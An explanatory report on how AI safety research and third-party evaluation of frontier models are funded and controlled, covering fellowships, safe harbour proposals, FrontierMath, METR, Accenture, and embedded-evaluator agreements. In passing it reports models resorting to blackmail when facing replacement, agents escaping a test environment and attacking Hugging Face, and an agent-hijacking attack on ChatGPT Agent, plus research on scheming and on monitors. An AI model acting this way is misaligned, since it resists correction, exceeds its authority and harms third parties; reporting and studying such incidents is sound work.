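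Non-profits can also run shared computing clusters. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research organisation, lets approved projects use its cluster without a limit on chips or hours, according to its *New Project Approval Form*. Researchers who use it don't have to rely on cloud companies, but CAIS staff must approve each new project.

Even Isambard-AI relies on private suppliers, since Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it around Nvidia's chips. This dependence is much weaker than dependence on cloud credits. Nvidia cannot take back chips it has already sold if it dislikes a paper, and it regains leverage only when the university needs repairs or a new machine. However, free computing time does not give researchers the weights of closed models.

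## What do AI developers fund directly, and what control do they keep?

AI developers support outside safety research through grants, fellowships, free use of their models and gifts to other organisations. They usually influence the choice of subject, and they can cut off access to closed models. When announcing their grants and fellowships, OpenAI and Anthropic don't claim a right to approve papers, but they don't promise not to interfere with them either.

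| Form of support | Who sets the topic | Who supervises | Access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants (2023) | Applicants, with a preference for topics OpenAI listed | No supervisor named | Money, part of it for computing | No rule in the announcement |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship (2026) | OpenAI lists priority areas | OpenAI mentors | Computing and API credits, no internal systems | OpenAI expects a paper, benchmark or dataset; no rule on approval |
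| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic mentors propose, fellows choose | Anthropic mentors | Mostly open models and public APIs | Fellows aim for public work; no rule on approval |
| Ordinary use of a released model | The researcher, within the terms of service | Nobody | Whatever customers get | The researcher, though the company can close her account |
| Gifts to the Youth AI Safety Institute | The institute | Common Sense Media, its parent | Money | The institute |

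### Grants and fellowships

In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Universities, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million each through OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

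OpenAI listed the topics it most wanted to fund, including weak-to-strong generalisation (how a strong model behaves when its supervisor is weaker than it is), interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and scalable oversight (using AI to help people check work too complex for them to judge alone). The list was long and open-ended, so most technical researchers could have fitted a project under it, but a study of whether companies should build such systems at all would have been harder to fit.

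At least half of the money for OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants came from Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, according to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*. If that is right, OpenAI set the priorities for at least twice as much money as it gave. The company had hoped the grants would bring new people into the field, but it disbanded the Superalignment team the year after opening them.

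Fellowships give a company more influence than grants do because its staff supervise the work. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship to run from September 2026 to February 2027. Its priority areas include safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a non-profit that supports AI safety research. They get free credits and advice from an OpenAI researcher but no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can test roughly what a paying customer can.

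Anthropic's programme is older and larger. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic says its mentors "pitch" ideas that match the company's research priorities, and fellows then choose a project and shape it with their mentor over four months. Fellows have some independence in choosing what to study, but only among questions that Anthropic already wants answered.

The programme offered fellows in cohorts starting in May and July 2026 $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, according to Anthropic. Four months on those terms cost about $125,000 per fellow. If all 200 fellows had received as much, the total would be about $25 million, two and a half times the Superalignment grant programme. This estimate is crude because earlier cohorts may have had different terms.

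Over 65% of the fellows have published work from the programme, some of it unflattering to the industry. In one project, fellows put 16 frontier models in simulated companies and let them send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict between goals, some models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail. Anthropic advertises this result, which suggests that it does not fund only reassuring research.

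The remaining third or so is harder to interpret, because recent fellows may not have finished and some projects fail. Anthropic does not say whether it has ever asked a fellow to hold back a paper. It could influence a paper without a formal rule, since the mentor helps plan the work from the start.

Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time at Anthropic, which says it has helped many others to work elsewhere. These hires benefit both the fellows and the company's safety teams. But the programme is partly a job interview, so a fellow who wants to be hired has a reason to please her mentor, whatever the terms on publication.

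### Free use of models

Developers also give selected researchers free or early use of their models. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to use its next models before release. OpenAI also commissions work from a network of outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its flaws. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI chooses which members to call on and that some work as little as five to ten hours a year.

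Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They are less selective about who takes part, but they give the developer more control over which results get funded. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from its safety bounty if they only produce rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. The company has good reason not to pay for trivial findings, but a researcher who relies on bounties for income will look for the kinds of flaws that OpenAI pays for.

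### Terms of service and the safe harbour proposal

Researchers who take no money from a developer must still accept its terms of service to use its closed models. These terms often forbid the attacks that safety researchers need to try. For example, a ban on asking for weapon instructions is meant to stop criminals, but it also applies to a researcher testing whether the model would provide them.

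*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. An artist who had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted images lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Midjourney's terms included a warning to users who infringed copyright and cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money".

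A suspension can disrupt more than one experiment, because a researcher may need the same account for all her other work. Longpre and colleagues report that the risk leads some researchers to study milder attacks than they otherwise would. Others share their findings only with close contacts. Researchers also worry that companies could try to sue them under American laws against unauthorised access to computers and against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works.

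There is little evidence of how often this happens. Longpre and colleagues based their account of researchers' experience on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the people involved. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. But their sample leaves out anyone the terms deterred from doing the work at all, so it could understate the problem.

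They proposed that companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing, in two parts:

- The legal part is a promise not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised and waive any terms that forbid it.
- The technical part protects accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended wrongly. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might harm its interests.

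In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would normally keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, to give the company time to fix it. The proposal would not protect anyone who broke these rules, and a company's promise could not protect a researcher from criminal prosecution.

It is hard for AI developers to tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers, give them traceable keys to the model, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role in giving scientists access to Meta's social media data. Under such a system, the developer would no longer choose the researchers, though it could still refuse to work with a university it found inconvenient.

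After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour, which had covered conventional security research, to "academic model safety research". The authors welcomed this but found the scope unclear. At the time, Anthropic and Meta kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their promises gave much less protection to anyone planning a critical study.

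*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) repeated that companies often blocked safety research through restrictive terms or suspensions. This finding came from the earlier review of the same seven companies, so it provides little evidence of changes in the intervening year.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers over authorised research, and to support them if someone else does. CyberScoop names no frontier developer among the adopters, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered its questions.

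Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability without notice from the company. It says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. A short delay is normal in computer security, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Without a firm deadline, though, the company could delay publication indefinitely. A fixed limit, such as the 90 days in the safe harbour proposal, would prevent that.

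### Who owned FrontierMath?

The best-documented dispute over a developer's control of outside work concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to measure AI progress. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and Epoch then approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

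Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. It had asked for permission to name OpenAI, but did not receive it until shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. OpenAI said o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had solved less than 2%. On the same day as the o3 presentation, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper, but did not say who owned the problems or could see the answers.

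Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the FrontierMath benchmark did not know that OpenAI had funded it. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, when one of Epoch's contractors described it in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

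Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. In a later statement, Epoch took more of the blame. The contract had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, but it had told only some of them. OpenAI was responsible for the public secrecy, but Epoch could have told every mathematician enough to ask further questions or refuse to take part.

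It is unclear whether the access affected o3's score. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, denied that the company had used them to guide o3's development at all. Outsiders could not check either claim. Several commenters pointed out that a company can benefit from a private test without training on it, for example by running the test on many experimental versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score.

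The 50 problems with hidden solutions were meant to settle such doubts, but Epoch had not finished them when OpenAI announced the score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the result until it had run its own test, The Decoder reported. This record contains no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but the company announced a striking score on a test it owned before Epoch, whose name gave the test its credibility, could confirm the result.

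Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also contacted existing contributors individually. It did not give up commissioned work, and OpenAI had already ordered a harder set of problems. This seems reasonable, since disclosure lets mathematicians decide whether to help. But disclosure does not reduce the advantage one developer gets from owning a test on which its rivals also compete.

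### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films, games and apps for parents, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026. The institute tests the AI products that children use, publishes the results and sets safety standards. It began with a budget of $20 million a year. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, the social media company Pinterest, philanthropies and wealthy individuals.

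Common Sense Media discloses the conflict of interest on the institute's website: "Some of our funders make AI products that we test". It claims sole responsibility for the institute's standards, research and evaluations, and complete editorial independence. In its launch statement, Common Sense Media (2026) adds that current employees and affiliates of funders cannot join the board of advisers. That is stricter than the Alignment Project, whose advisers include an OpenAI board member. But the rule allows former employees, and one adviser, John Giannandrea, once ran AI work at Apple and Google.

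The technology writer John Gruber (2026) was sceptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". Geoffrey Fowler, a former Washington Post columnist who now works for the institute, had already said that the funders get no say over what it publishes. He pointed out that he had criticised Amazon while its founder, Jeff Bezos, owned the Post. This speaks well of Fowler, but the institute needs $20 million every year, and a company that dislikes its ratings can stop giving even without editorial control.

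In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, Hendrix (2026) put the objection to Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense's AI work. Reed replied that the money comes from a mix of sources, that companies have no say in the tests or results, and that Common Sense has spent 20 years annoying the companies it rates. He also said government might do the job better in principle, but the current American government was not inclined to.

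The record partly supports him. Common Sense rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk", the same as Google's Gemini product for schools, although the OpenAI Foundation is a funder and Google is not listed as one. It rated Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk" and xAI's Grok "unacceptable". But these ratings predate the institute's launch, so they cannot show how it behaves once it depends on this money. Comparing later ratings for funders and non-funders would provide better evidence, especially if other testers had examined the same products.

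The institute could also publish how much each funder gives. Its website names the funders but lists no amounts, so readers cannot tell what share of the budget comes from the industry. The institute could easily do without the money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation if they together gave 5% of its budget, but not if they gave 60%.

In January 2026, Common Sense and OpenAI also merged their competing California ballot proposals on children's safety into one measure (Common Sense Media, 2026). Reed says the institute itself will not campaign, but it belongs to an organisation that does, in this case as an ally of a company whose products the institute tests. The alliance may well have produced a better law than two rival campaigns would have, but it also gives Common Sense a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI that is unrelated to the institute's budget.

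Common Sense also passes money on to researchers. Its Catalyst Fund supports Harvard research on AI and young people, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing AI and Youth Safety Research Initiative* (2026). If a developer's gift reached a scientist this way, the intermediary would protect her from pressure, but readers of her paper might never learn where the money came from.

### When is a developer's help worth the loss of control?

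Developers' involvement is easiest to justify when only they can supply what the research needs. OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute test its safeguards against biological misuse, and gave the institute versions of its models with some guardrails removed and prototypes of unreleased safeguards. It also let the testers read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, and switched off some protections so that the testers could attack one component at a time. Researchers who refused all help from OpenAI would have kept their independence but learned much less about the safeguards.

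This argument only weakly supports the fellowships, because OpenAI's fellows get no internal access and Anthropic's mostly use models that anyone can use. A philanthropy could pay for the same stipends and computing, but it would have more trouble replacing the mentors, since many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

MATS, a research and training non-profit, runs a ten-week fellowship with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere, so fellows need not be tied to one company's priorities. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, fellows receive $5,000 a month, a further $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Anthropic pays considerably more, but MATS applicants can look for a mentor outside the AI developers within the same programme, which gives them more choice over the research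 agenda.

Defenders of AI developers can also argue that some work would never happen without the developers' money. This is plausible for FrontierMath, since Epoch had tried several funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for most of it. But the argument is a weaker defence of the contract, because OpenAI could have paid for the same problems while letting Epoch name its sponsor from the start and withhold the answers from OpenAI. Besiroglu regretted that Epoch had not pushed harder for openness, which suggests that he thought better terms were possible.

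## Who pays the evaluators who test developers' models?

Donors pay some of the evaluators who test frontier models, developers pay others, and taxpayers fund the public institutes. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, relies on donations. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. All three kinds of evaluator have something to lose from an unwelcome report.

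| Who pays | Example | What an unwelcome report could cost the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | METR | Access to unreleased models, and free use of released ones |
| The developer | Accenture at Anthropic | Access, the fee and other business with the developer |
| Taxpayers | UK AI Security Institute | Access, where the developer cooperates voluntarily |

### METR's donations and free tokens

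METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Astralis and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives public money from the UK AI Security Institute and through a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

METR's first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a group of donors that works through the conference organisation TED. In October 2024 the group committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND for a joint project on testing models before release, according to RAND (2024). In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is nearly as much as the UK AI Security Institute's planned annual budget, although the commitments may be spread over several years.

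Money may no longer be METR's main constraint. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree, given how much AI companies pay. By autumn 2026 she had told Business Insider that METR could not hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports.

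METR has also become stricter about whose money it takes. In the same forum post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. This seems to include gifts that an employee recommends through a donor-advised fund.

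This rule is expensive because Anthropic's employees are the most likely source of new money for independent safety research. METR still has some financial ties to the industry, since it accepts money from Schmidt Sciences and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose donors include early investors in Anthropic.

Developers also give METR free tokens, the units in which they measure model usage. METR uses the tokens for evaluations, research and its own engineering, so it has to raise less money. If a developer withdrew them, METR could probably use donations to pay for access to released models. METR rightly discloses the tokens on the same page where it says it refuses money from companies. It also promises to disclose, in its assessments of companies, any conflict of interest it couldn't remove.

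### Who paid for the Hugging Face investigation?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face over several days. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI, and Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

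Both investigators were therefore financially independent of OpenAI, but they would need its permission to look at its records again.

Another project from the same summer shows that an evaluator gains little bargaining power by refusing payment. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI testing the system the company uses to monitor its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which stayed on the premises.

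OpenAI received a full 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. These terms were strict for a trial with two outside evaluators, though OpenAI had some excuse for caution so soon after a serious breach.

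### Public institutes

A public institute doesn't need fees from developers or the goodwill of donors. However, the British and American institutes have worked with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. CAISI stands for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American centre's former name.

In July 2025, CAISI's staff looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and it attacked the product again after release. Its staff found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems that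 the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

This work was useful, and OpenAI published it. But OpenAI presents the case as an example of successful cooperation, so the case gives little idea of how a developer would treat a finding it wanted to hide.

Unlike METR, governments can hold up a model's release, which puts them in a strong position to ask for access. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites several outlets reporting that the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. But a government institute depends on politicians for its budget and leadership. CAISI had only a small budget, and its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, as Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported.

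### The September pledges

Evaluators had worked inside developers before September 2026, but only in small trials. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that OpenAI would follow. He said its evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

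The White House Accord followed on 29 September. It is a voluntary agreement between the US government and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI that provides for independent evaluations. OpenAI says it committed to independent assessments of its safety controls. This is a weaker promise than Altman's, because a company can have its controls assessed without giving anyone employee-level access.

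Neither the pledges nor the accord settled who should pay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that independent evaluation has no established funding system, and that no standard exists for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money in the long run. Until such funding exists, it plans to try several arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while METR and other organisations would use their own funds.

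### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership on 18 September under which Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Faculty's evaluators are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch models in training, follow release decisions and talk to staff.

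Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic's investment alone would average at least $200 million a year, more than governments spent on AI safety in 2025. However, the companies may not invest as much as they expect. "Capacity" could also include recruitment, training and software as well as evaluations, so not all of the money would necessarily pay for testing Anthropic's models.

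Accenture also has a commercial reason to want Anthropic to do well. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) recounts that the companies formed a partnership in 2025 to build Claude, Anthropic's model, into the work of Accenture's clients. Accenture bought Faculty later, in March 2026. If Faculty's evaluators published a finding that Claude leaks confidential documents when it works as an agent, Accenture's consultants would find it harder to sell their next Claude project.

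The fee itself may be a smaller problem. Accenture's revenue was $18.72 billion in one quarter, or about $75 billion a year at that rate. Even if Anthropic paid it the full $200 million every year, that would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. A small non-profit with one large customer would be hurt much more by losing the contract.

Investors seem to have valued the deal for more than its fees. Accenture's shares rose 6.65% around the announcement. Its quarterly profit and earnings per share imply about 616 million shares, so the rise added roughly $7.5 billion to the company's value, more than seven times what it expects to invest. Some of the rise may have had other causes, but if shareholders welcomed closer ties to Anthropic, Accenture's managers have a reason to protect those ties.

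The deal's advantages are that Accenture knows how businesses use AI and can deploy more people than a non-profit that struggles to recruit. The agreement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. If Accenture hopes to sell evaluation widely, it needs a reputation for honesty. But its customers would be the developers, who may prefer an evaluator known for criticising their models tactfully.

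### What METR may publish about Anthropic

METR has had to negotiate its rights with developers step by step. It said in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that developers had given it some non-public access and compute credits, but that it had no formal arrangements with them as an evaluator. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and private information. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

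Anthropic offered the evaluator METR much better terms on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how the models are built.

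METR may also tell readers what sort of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified, which it could not do after its summer visit to OpenAI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio and others at the lowest of three levels carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. In October the only evaluator at the highest level was METR, which Anthropic did not pay. Accenture had not yet reached that level, perhaps because its work had barely begun.

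Redaction can still remove important findings from a public report, as it did in METR's report on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. But the public version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, as METR acknowledged in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

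The report is decent but not conclusive evidence that METR is independent of Anthropic. METR published a conclusion that could lead to tighter rules for Anthropic, but Anthropic had been making similar claims itself. Readers who cannot see the evidence behind the report have to trust METR's judgment of it, which would be harder if Anthropic paid METR's salaries.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of embedded assessments. California had just sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will examine.

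| Assessor | What it examines | Limits of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | One training run in the first phase |
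| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | The tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training |

METR's policy rules out a fee from OpenAI, but Apollo Research's does not. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as in larger and better-established industries. This position is reasonable, because an evaluator that refuses fees has to persuade donors to pay for work that mostly benefits others. But a fee also gives an evaluator a reason to want the next contract. This problem is most serious for Goodfire, which will help OpenAI's researchers debug their training runs and improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

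Apollo has the most detailed public terms on scope. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Precise claims are easier to refute than a general assurance of safety, but they also leave gaps. If a model misbehaved a week after the agreed period ended, Apollo would have no right under the agreement to investigate.

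METR will study only one training run, a narrower scope, but it has more freedom. OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities within that run and decide which searches and experiments to try. The run is a good choice because it is OpenAI's largest of its kind to date.

Apollo will get much more access than customers do, including code, training data, test results and records of what OpenAI changed during training. It can also query versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

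The same principle applies to redaction. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not because the finding looks bad. Suppose Apollo finds that training rewarded a model for deceiving its testers. OpenAI could ask Apollo to leave out the transcripts that prove it, and Apollo could still publish the conclusion and explain how their absence weakens the case. Apollo therefore remains free to criticise OpenAI, but outsiders can be left unable to check the criticism. "Confidential" also covers more than the categories on Anthropic's list, at least as the two companies' evaluators and press reports describe them.

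A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo needs either OpenAI's confirmation or a log that shows the gap. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes. It also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report, although Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI refused to attest and how this limits its conclusions.

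Disclosure of conflicts matters here because the assessors have ties to OpenAI. Apollo has done joint research with the company and tested GPT-5.6 Sol for it in July 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives, and it does suggest that Goodfire values remaining a separate company. Still, readers of Goodfire's findings on OpenAI should know that OpenAI once considered buying it.

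Individual evaluators face a similar temptation, because the company they assess could later hire them. Hashim compares AI companies' hiring of outside experts to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they police. He notes that a junior research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in economics or philosophy. A researcher who spends four months inside a developer meets the people who could offer her such a job. A cooling-off period, which bars evaluators from joining the company they assessed until some time has passed, would reduce the temptation. Extending it to all frontier developers would also address developers' fear that evaluators will take their secrets to a rival, but it would make evaluators harder to recruit, which METR already finds difficult.

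### Is this the access that Altman promised?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees point out what an evaluator has missed.

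According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides have a point, because the access is deep compared with what evaluators usually got before 2026 but shallow compared with an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, partly because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. OpenAI may well be keeping to the Accord, the weaker of the two commitments, while it works towards the pledge.

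The best argument against OpenAI's caution is that Anthropic had gone further a month earlier. OpenAI could answer that it is admitting four organisations, and that each additional person with broad access makes a leak more likely. This might justify approved lists in a pilot, but it does not explain why OpenAI could not have given a single trusted team more access.

### The three dismissals

Employees will talk to evaluators only if they think it is safe. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them link their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators.

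Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

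Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the dismissals signalled to the remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. OpenAI also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports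 that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what their jobs allowed them to share. OpenAI may have a good reason not to publish this, but it is asking outsiders to trust it on the point in dispute. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI did not drop METR, which was among the four organisations that signed in November.

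Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the episode could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. An approved list might help if OpenAI also told the employees on it clearly what they could say, because they would then know that the company had authorised them to talk. Korbak was the company's official contact, and by his account this did not protect him.

### Shared funders and shared staff

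The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on the conditions under which embedded evaluators should work. One condition is that developers rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the forum's own members meet this standard.

Joe Bak-Coleman, who also co-wrote the paper on industrial selection, argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that these charities help create evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy.

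Bak-Coleman illustrates how this might look to the public by imagining oil companies in place of AI companies, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures". He then applies the test in METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He expects people to reply that some donors have given up their shares and some former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this doesn't address the problem, which is the structure and how it looks, whatever the individuals intend.

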